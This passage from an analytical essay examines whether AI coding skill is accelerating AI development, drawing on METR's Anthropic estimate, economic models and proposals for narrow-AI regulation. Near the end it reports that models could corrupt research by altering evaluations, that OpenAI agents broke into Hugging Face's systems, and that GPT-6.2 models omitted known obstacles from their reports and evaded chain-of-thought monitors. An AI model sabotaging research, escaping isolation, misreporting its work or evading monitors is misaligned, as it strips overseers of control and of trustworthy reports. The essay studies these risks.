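Eth and Davidson raise these estimates because the figures omit gains from post-training and scaffolds, and because new models can also do things that earlier ones could not do at all. Each adjustment might double *r*, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because compute grew while researchers made these gains, and a software-driven explosion would have to happen without that growth. The upward and downward adjustments are both judgements, and the final range allows for either a slowdown or an explosion. They put the probability of an explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that AI has fully automated research, the amount of hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene.

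The estimates already account for the common objection that ideas get harder to find, since *r* measures how quickly improvements become harder. For example, developers can remove duplicate pages from their training data and correct the balance between a model's size and its data only once each. The objection has force only if improvements start to become harder more quickly than they did in the past.

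Software progress could well slow if the number of chips stayed the same. Each increase in compute has let researchers look for methods that work only in larger models, and they would lose that source of new ideas. But software probably has a lot of room to improve. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI models of early 2025 needed nearly 10²⁶ for training. The comparison suggests that models could learn about a hundred times as efficiently, though estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain and this one leaves out everything the brain inherits from evolution.

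### Automating more of the research

The formula for *r* assumes that AI does all the research, but a model that only does engineering does just part of it. If engineering is 60 per cent of the work, Amdahl's law limits research to 2.5 times its old pace, however fast the engineering becomes. For gains to keep compounding, AI has to take over more and more of the other 40 per cent, including research judgement.

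Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, centres his model on the distinction between two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. He separates them because the usual models treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his model, an explosion requires enough of both kinds of progress. Without more efficiency, the chips support no more automated researchers than before, and without more capability, research is held up by the tasks that only people can do.

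Tadepalli calculates a version of *r* for efficiency and another for capability. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold, which gives ln 2.5 ÷ ln 2.4, or 1.07 with his unrounded figures. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. He infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. After excluding growth from extra compute, he gets a return of 3.45.

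Both figures are above 1, so these central estimates narrowly imply an explosion. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over the range of published evidence, 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations produced one. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the simulations. In his analysis, the main uncertainty is how quickly AI gets cheaper at research tasks it can already do. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

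The high return on capability depends on Tadepalli's questionable assumption that longer tasks are harder, so a model that can do week-long tasks can also do every shorter one. But deciding whether to trust a small trial of a data filter might take an hour and still be harder for a model than a week of debugging. If the work left to people is short but needs good judgement, longer time horizons will automate less of it than Tadepalli predicts. He acknowledges that he also counts only the chips that run automated researchers, leaving out those used for experiments and training. If Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimate is right, research could stall even if both of his conditions hold.

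### Losses along the way

In his Interconnects essay, Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement". He accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI, but he thinks friction will make progress look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. He thinks the range of research that agents can automate is too narrow, and he also makes two arguments about what happens when companies add more agents.

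Lambert argues that people run out of useful things for AI agents to do. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can keep 30 or 40 busy, but he doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to have similar ideas. Economists describe such duplication by raising research effort to a power below 1. If the power is 0.5, ten times as many agents produce only about three times as much progress. Lambert's other argument is that people will keep control of resources. They may let agents work freely on small optimisations that cost less than a million dollars a day, but he thinks they are unlikely to hand over billions of dollars of compute.

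Eth and Davidson expect less duplication among AI systems than among people, because copies can share knowledge and coordinate more easily. The evidence so far is mixed. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project drifted towards the same few ideas, but giving each a vague starting direction was enough to spread them out. A model could also set tasks for other models, so the number of tasks would no longer be limited by how many a person can think of. But it would need to judge which tasks are worth doing, so better coding alone would not solve Lambert's problem.

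Lambert also says that better infrastructure produces fixed improvements in the speed and scale of experiments. If he is right, the fourth premise of the argument from coding skill is true and the fifth is false. A company benefits from each faster kernel in every later run, but the kernel doesn't make the next one easier to find.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a formula for how much loss the process can tolerate. It works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which tells whether each case leads to more or less than one new case. For AI research, the number is

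*R* = *χa*/*h*,

where *a* is how strongly a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and training to reach the next model, and *h* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, a small gain in capability leads to larger ones later. Below 1, its effect fades.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *a* is 3, *h* starts at 2, and half of the benefit survives, so *R* is 0.75. As AI improves, more of the benefit survives and *R* rises slightly above 1. Then progress gets harder, and *R* falls back to about 0.75 by the time AI is halfway to the limit of current methods. AI reaches that point in 12.9 years instead of 24 because of this brief period of strong feedback and the weaker feedback before and after it. But Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured *a*, *χ* or *h*. The scenario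 shows only that self-improvement can be strong and temporary.

The formula is still useful for thinking about coding skill. Agents that write better code may raise *a*, but if their code waits for review, *χ* falls and *R* may not change. More staff or chips speed up progress, but in the simplest version of the model they don't change *R*, so a company can move fast without its gains compounding.

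The time between an improvement and its effect on later research also limits how fast progress can accelerate. If *R* is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the extra progress from a small gain takes at least about ten months to double, however much research the company does. Training runs account for much of this delay, and Eth and Davidson argue that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten them. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last, the total stays under eight months, however many runs there are. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the total stays under 20 months. But efficiency gains that go into shorter runs can't also go into better models, so the delay slows progress even when it doesn't stop the acceleration.

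In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition and try to compare it with data. They add up two effects of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement. The direct effect is usually too weak to sustain growth because ideas get harder to find. The other effect comes from more capable AI doing better research. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of improvement by 0.4 per cent, the effect through AI has to add more than 0.6 per cent for progress to accelerate by itself.

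They calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI R&D at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9 per cent, though it seems to be rising. The calculation is rough and relies on how much engineers say AI helps them, so it is weak evidence about how close companies are to the threshold.

In their model, progress can also accelerate in narrow abilities alone. The loop needs AI that finds better algorithms, and such AI could improve quickly while remaining mediocre at most other work, as the third premise requires. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might get better at some kinds of optimisation and not others. The improvements it can't find would then hold back the whole process, much as the slow four weeks do in the Amdahl's law example.

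## Whether AI has sped up AI development so far

Economic models don't establish how much engineering skill speeds up AI progress, so the practical question is whether companies that rely on AI for their engineering now produce better models sooner. Answering it requires showing that models are improving faster than before, then separating AI's contribution from that of more chips, more staff and new ideas. METR tried to do both at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

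### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcounts, staff surveys and records of how efficient Anthropic's training had become. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

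The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Such an index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model gains more points for solving harder tasks. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date most Anthropic employees got access to them. Three of these models, which The Indian Express lists under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026.

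METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. For example, if Anthropic's models had been gaining ten points a year before, they would now be gaining nineteen.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how task difficulty is distributed. An improvement from 80 to 90 per cent on a benchmark is small if the extra tasks solved are only slightly harder than the others, and large if they are much harder. Under different assumptions about this distribution, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that almost all of METR's variations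 still came out at around two.

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement draws on other internal evidence as well as the index, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. To double the pace, some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast.

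### A steeper line or a single jump

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. According to Rodriguez, Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. When he allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. In the example of nineteen points a year, he would be right if five of those points came from a jump that Anthropic could not repeat every year.

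METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company's training compute can grow steadily while one model gets an unusually large share of it. The models that came after Mythos provide a better answer. The blogger Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a jump and the pace has otherwise stayed the same. That argument is harder to make once the unreleased models are included, because their scores kept rising along the steeper line. Still, three models over a few months are not much to base a trend on.

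Another reply, from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, is that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders cannot judge how much weight that evidence deserves.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which raises a further doubt. METR suggests that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may look slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. If Anthropic was partly catching up, the steeper slope is weaker evidence of how fast a leading company can advance. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of efficiency and capability appeared earlier, checked the result against public data, expecting to cast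 doubt on it. According to Rodriguez, the check convinced him the result was right.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A faster pace is evidence for the fourth premise only if AI caused it. Other things were also changing at Anthropic, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. New data or a research breakthrough could also have helped. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but argues that these causes explain the start of the acceleration better than its persistence. By October 2026, its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

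That figure is a subjective estimate. METR had no experiment in which some of Anthropic's teams worked without AI, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. The published evidence for the figure is mostly timing and interviews. Progress sped up around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. AI could explain that timing, but so could any other change Anthropic made that autumn.

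The interviews are more useful because they describe how AI might have had this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more. Another described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Both accounts fit the mechanism in the fourth premise, but they don't show how many of the extra ideas improved a model.

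An earlier acceleration shows how easily someone could credit AI with a change that had another cause. In spring 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and found an acceleration in three. The cause was reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. People developed that method, and it raised scores whether or not AI helped to build it. METR's starting period already includes Anthropic's first reasoning models, so their arrival alone is unlikely to explain a rise after October 2025, though a later improvement in how Anthropic trains them could explain part of it.

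Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. On its own, it still could not make the most important contributions to training a model, though staff described early signs of more independent work in several parts of the process.

### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

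The unpublished material includes most of METR's best evidence and its analysis of what might hold progress back. Readers can therefore see the slope of one index but cannot check most of the case for AI's 80 per cent share. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

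Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions partly on commercial grounds, but he also wrote that the details could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat. If he is right, the redacted pages describe methods other companies could copy, which suggests that at least some of the acceleration comes from specific techniques. AI could still be the main cause, because it may have found or tested those techniques, or the techniques may be ways of using AI.

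### Anthropic's threshold of two

Anthropic had published lower figures before METR finished. Its safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the speed-up had not yet reached twofold. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI, but according to Zvi, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

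Differences in dates and definitions explain most of the apparent conflict with METR's estimate. "At least 1.5" is compatible with METR's 1.9, and METR had newer data. The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released.

The definitions matter more, because METR's 1.9 measures the whole acceleration, whatever caused it, while Anthropic's threshold covers only the part that comes from AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, it has added 0.72, making progress about 1.7 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to be 2.25. METR's central estimates therefore support Anthropic's September finding, although both are uncertain enough to allow the opposite conclusion.

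The August statement is harder to defend. Using figures from the private version of the risk report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that Anthropic considered its central estimate more likely too high than too low, but also wrote privately that the overall acceleration might plausibly have passed two. "Less than two" accurately described the central estimate but gave the public little idea how close to two it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

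Anthropic has since changed its position. According to Rodriguez, the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the line, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. It had not yet announced what it would do as a result. The change looks more like a response to newer models and expected progress than an admission that the September finding was wrong.

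### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR based its case partly on interviews and surveys, which it had already shown can be misleading. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When they could use AI, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

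Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had just done the work and still misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, which matters as much as the size of their error.

AI slowed the developers down because they knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to explain, and because the models' suggestions often fell short of the projects' high standards. Developers then spent time reading and correcting code they could have written themselves. The trial was small, and its tools are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps an engineer at Anthropic in late 2026.

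METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI, and new participants in 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because the trial had started to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. Others ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on one task hard to define. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

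The first trial gives a rough idea of how wrong self-estimates can be. The developers believed AI had cut their time to 0.80 of what it would have been without AI, but the true figure was 1.19, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, the median estimate of a fourfold productivity gain from March 2026 would fall to 2.7-fold, and the average estimate of twelvefold from October would fall to about eightfold. There is no reason to expect the error to be the same, and it could be larger for people who no longer remember working without AI. But an error of the size METR measured would not turn gains this large into a slowdown.

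Self-estimates also vary with the question and the people who answer it. In a survey of 349 technical workers summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, the median estimate was that AI tools had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR doubted even those figures. In the Slack polls behind the estimate of twelve, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions. Infobae notes that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company equally.

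In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposes a stricter meaning for such numbers. AI makes labour four times as fast if a company would be just as happy to give up AI and have every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were this useful. An engineer who produces four times as much code could sincerely report a fourfold gain without coming close to this standard.

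Counts of code don't rely on people's memory, but they require other assumptions. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code as before and each line is worth as much as before, standard economic models all imply that researchers have become more than twice as productive. In one simple model, research output is proportional to code raised to a power *α*, which measures the importance of coding in the job. Eight times the code then gives 8^*α* times the output, which is more than double if *α* is above one-third. But if half of the new lines are padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and *α* must be above one-half for output to more than double. Anthropic considers the eightfold figure an overstatement. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and he notes that no one but Claude checked his mathematics.

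High self-estimates could also be consistent with a much smaller effect on the company. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55 per cent of Anthropic's research work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would be about twice as fast. That would match METR's estimate, so both estimates could be right. Many other combinations give the same result, so the match doesn't confirm the poll, but it shows why the figure of twelve is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

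### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

The fifth premise requires more than a doubled pace, because scores should rise faster and faster if gains compound. METR's published estimate compares one slope before October 2025 with one slope after it, so it can't distinguish a single doubling from continuing acceleration. METR does mention signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and gives these as one reason it might be underestimating the acceleration.

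Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough, because each index point raises research productivity by 9 per cent and the required gain is 15 per cent. Over ten points, gains of 9 per cent compound to 2.4 times the original productivity, compared with about four times for gains of 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues' result does not contradict METR's, because feedback below the threshold still speeds up research. If the engineers' reports behind the 9 per cent figure are as inflated as those in METR's first trial, the feedback is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues think, and the threshold is further away. On the other hand, their work came out before METR had examined the newest internal models.

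Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raises another doubt in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though newer models have done much better on other tests. If he is right, some of the progress on benchmarks may not carry over to the work that produces better models, which would break the loop that the fifth premise describes. OpenAI's data on its agents' everyday work are more favourable, with success rates generally rising between January and July 2026. But staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may have become better at picking suitable ones. The agents could also take over more of the routine work while making no progress on the hardest tasks.

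METR's estimate has a similar weakness, because AECI covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Such grades can be too high. In a study listed among METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Scores can also understate progress. METR points out that AI's mathematics scores have not accelerated much, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It is unclear which error is larger for AI research, where some tasks have a clear measure of success and others, such as deciding what a failed experiment means, do not.

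METR also looked for limits that might soon stop the acceleration and found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. This counts against the view that a lack of chips already prevents faster engineering from having much effect. The finding is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI took over far more of the research, since compute for experiments might become scarce only then. METR is not confident in the finding, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

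Some well-informed sceptics have still changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but he said METR's report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. His reaction matters because he had committed to a lower figure in advance, but it is not independent evidence because he was responding to the same partly redacted report.

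Testing the fifth premise may become harder just as it becomes more important. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update on public models from 20 November, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Researchers will need harder tasks to find out whether the line is still getting steeper, and tasks that depend on research judgement are the hardest to write and grade.

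## What the argument means for proposals to keep AI narrow

Some proposals for limiting the dangers of AI would permit powerful narrow systems and restrict general ones. The reasoning is that a program that surpasses people only at chess, or only at predicting the shapes of proteins, cannot run a company or outwit a government. Machine-learning engineering is a difficult case for these proposals because a system with narrow competence can have broad effects if its job is to build other systems. A regulator could test such a system on everything from biology to persuasion and find nothing alarming, yet the system could still help produce the general model that the rules are meant to prevent.

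### A coding model on a training codebase

Suppose a regulator licenses a model for software work only, after checking that it is no better than an amateur at biology, persuasion or military planning. An AI company buys a licence and uses the model on its billing system. A month later, the company gives the model access to the code that trains its next general model.

The model's first job there is to fix an ordinary bug that keeps stalling the data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips. The fix lets the company do 5 per cent more training in the same time. The model then rewrites a scheduler that leaves chips idle between jobs, which raises the productive part of each day from 80 to 88 per cent, a gain of 10 per cent. Next it writes the faster attention kernel described earlier, which increases training by another 11 per cent. Together, these changes let the same chips do about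 28 per cent more training, since 1.05 × 1.10 × 1.11 is 1.28. The extra training will make the general model better, although the coding model has done only software work.

Later jobs gradually shift from software maintenance to AI research, although every task still consists of writing and running programs. The model writes a data filter, then a script that trains fifty small models with different versions of the filter, compares them and puts the best version forward for a larger trial. The licence doesn't prevent this because it restricts what the model is able to do, not what it works on.

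Such a licence would still be useful, since nobody could use the model to design a pathogen. The loophole also matters less if some of the argument's premises are false. If good engineering requires broad ability, the model would have failed the regulator's tests. If gains don't compound, the company would gain little beyond its 28 per cent.

A model that works on AI research could corrupt it, and this danger doesn't depend on speed. OpenAI describes it in the system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model could alter evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such changes may look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but they can compromise later models if reviewers miss them. The licensed coding model would have the same opportunities, however limited its knowledge of biology, and careless errors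 by such a model could do similar damage.

### Limits on compute and capability

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) more carefully than by a simple line between narrow and general. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) bases the definition on three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre would "close the gates" to it and have developers build "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it avoids this combination and stays under human control. The *Keep the Future Human* website adds that nobody should build systems that combine the three until their security can be guaranteed.

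Under close supervision, the licensed coding model has a lot of intelligence in one field and little autonomy. If the company lets it run experiments alone for a week, it gains autonomy but still lacks generality, so it stays outside the combination that worries Aguirre most.

He does recognise the loop, though. He writes that AI contributes more and more to its own improvement, and that a runaway is likely once it matches human researchers at AI research. His main measures also don't depend entirely on classifying systems correctly. He wants governments to track developers' compute and set hard caps on how much they use to train and run models. Security features in the chips would help enforce the caps. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability for harm, while safe harbours would protect those who build more limited ones. Specialised systems would face oversight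 in proportion to their risk.

The caps deal with the coding model better than the proposal's other parts do. A training run over the limit is illegal whether people or an AI wrote the training program, and a limit on running models restricts how many agents a company can put to work on research. But better engineering gradually weakens a cap on training. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Aschenbrenner estimated, after four years a training run at the limit would achieve what once took 100 times as much compute. If coding models doubled that pace, the factor would be 10,000. These figures are probably too high, because progress might slow once developers could no longer experiment on ever larger models. Regulators would still have to keep lowering the cap, and they would need to know how fast algorithms were improving. Companies treat that information as a trade secret.

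The company that builds the general model would be liable, which makes sense because that company decides to build it. The supplier of the coding model might qualify for a safe harbour. Whether it should qualify depends on whether "proportionate" oversight of a specialised system takes account of what the system helps to build.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limiting capability instead. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want shared safety standards to set how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits would change as safety techniques improve, and companies would have to prove that their safeguards were good enough before a model passed a set level. Like Aguirre's caps, such a limit would apply to the general model no matter who wrote its code. The proposal does not specify how the limit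 would be enforced.

The measure they prefer, perplexity combined with other evaluations, is poorly suited to detecting an AI that specialises in engineering. Jha's pruned coding model had more than double its original perplexity on general chat but wrote short programs as well as before. Under a limit based on general text, it would count as far weaker than the original. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. The other evaluations would therefore have to test engineering directly.

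### A ban on AI improving AI

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, addresses the loophole directly. The blogger starship006 (2024) lists its four safety conditions: no AI may improve AI, be capable of breaking out of its environment, or be "unbounded", and developers must limit the general intelligence of their systems so that they can't become superhuman at general tasks. The plan therefore restricts generality but doesn't rely on that alone. Under the first condition, the licensed model could work on the billing system but not on the training code.

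To enforce such a ban, inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming. They could look for several kinds of evidence, though each would be hard to interpret in some cases.

| Evidence | Clear case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| What the code does | A program that trains a language model | Fast matrix multiplication, which weather models also use |
| Where the code goes | A company's private training codebase | An open-source compiler that every AI company uses |
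| Who wrote it | An agent whose changes are logged | A researcher who retypes a model's suggestion |
| What the result is for | The company's next general model | A small model that detects card fraud |

The location of the code is probably the most practical test. An AI company knows which codebase trains its models and can log every program that has access to it. It is much harder to establish whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Anthropic wants to know how much of its code Claude writes, but its tracing still has gaps, and a company with something to hide could easily create more. A rule based on location would miss improvements to shared tools outside the company, but those benefit everyone and give no single developer a lead.

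A rule can work even if its boundary is blurry. Tax authorities in the United States and Britain already separate research from routine software development, because companies can claim tax relief for research. They dispute individual claims, but the schemes work. Under a ban, however, companies would want their work to count as routine, and those that successfully misclassified it would gain an advantage over competitors who obeyed.

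"AI" is as hard to define as "research". Other language models wrote training examples and checked tasks for Frontis-MA1, and many developers use models in a similar way. Taken literally, a ban on AI improving AI would end this practice and might also forbid a hyperparameter tuner that is a small learned model. Regulators could exempt weak tools, but they would then need a way to measure how much a tool contributes to research.

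Starship006 thought the plan's conditions were fairly burdensome and that the policies needed to meet them would probably be unpopular. The burden has grown since 2024. Anthropic would have to replace the AI that writes more than 80 per cent of its new code, and its engineers would lose much of the speed they have gained. But ControlAI wants the ban to slow developers down, which it could not do without burdening them.

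### Drexler's case for bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that, contrary to what much of this debate assumes, AI could automate AI research without being a single powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he described AI research as a collection of tasks that separate services could perform. Each service would receive a request and a budget for a bounded job, deliver a result and stop. Some services would develop new ones, so AI would improve AI, but no system would need long-term goals of its own or a plan for the whole process.

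To build the data filter, one service could propose rules for spotting bad pages, another could write the program, a third could train small models with and without the filter, and a fourth could check whether the difference might be due to chance. A person would then read the comparison and decide whether to pay for a larger trial. The services that write and test the program wouldn't need information about what the company plans to do with the final model.

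Drexler's later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, argues that this kind of improvement is already happening. Researchers once had to work out by hand how to adjust the parameters of each type of model. Programs such as Theano automated this mathematics and helped open a specialist craft to many more people. More recently, better search methods have often made choosing hyperparameters at least ten times more efficient than trying every combination on a grid. Drexler thinks that removing one bottleneck brings a modest gain, but that removing all of them would amount to a revolution. He regards the full automation of research tasks as only a matter of time.

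He also answers the objection that someone or something general has to coordinate the specialised tools. He argues that coordination is a task that another service can perform, and that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". A collection of specialised systems can be general even if none of its members is. He accepts that today's language models are fairly general and fill human-like roles, such as interpreting requests and judging results. But they respond to requests from people, and he sees no reason to turn them into one independent agent, because he thinks open, steerable systems are just as useful and less risky.

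Current practice supports a good deal of this. Many of the gains described in earlier sections came from separate improvements, such as kernels, scaffolds and data tools. People at OpenAI also still decide whether to develop or deploy a system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports.

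If Drexler is right, a policy that permits narrow tools and forbids general agents would do little to slow AI development, because the permitted tools could together automate the research. A regulator who inspected the tools one by one would also miss how general they are in combination. On his account, people could still direct the process as it accelerated, provided they kept the tools separate and made the important decisions themselves.

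The main reply is that companies won't keep this arrangement, because it is slower. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each step takes a service one hour to carry out and a person three hours to review. The project takes 40 hours. If one agent carries out all ten steps and a person spends three hours reviewing only the final result, the project takes 13 hours. A company whose competitors have dropped the intermediate reviews has a strong reason to do the same. Drexler notes that people with the opposing view sometimes expect today's varied systems to collapse almost inevitably into a single opaque agent. He replies that people are working hard to prevent this and that their efforts are "probably adequate".

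Anthropic's figures suggest that the pressure is real, since the share of research that Claude leads rose sharply during 2026 and people read very few of the flagged transcripts. This is still far from a single agent being in charge, but people are making fewer of the intermediate decisions. The services are also less separate than they look, because the work, the review and the monitoring of agents are often done by copies of one general model, which share the same blind spots.

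Bounded services also need reliable boundaries. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that isolating a model from other computers is not enough. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, which counts somewhat against Drexler's belief that the safer design is equally useful.

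People who direct research also depend on what the agents tell them. According to the passages Zvi quotes, OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. A person can approve every step and still have little control if the reports are misleading. Drexler seems right about how AI improves AI, but the 2026 evidence gives less support to his confidence that people will stay in charge of the process.

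### Research ability as a risk threshold

The largest developers' safety frameworks treat the ability to do AI research as a risk in its own right, much like the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, regardless of whether the model is narrow. The table gives definitions from the companies' published policies, with OpenAI's taken from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

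| Company and level | Definition | Latest published status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Has the same effect as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | GPT-6.2 Astra rated High, not Critical |
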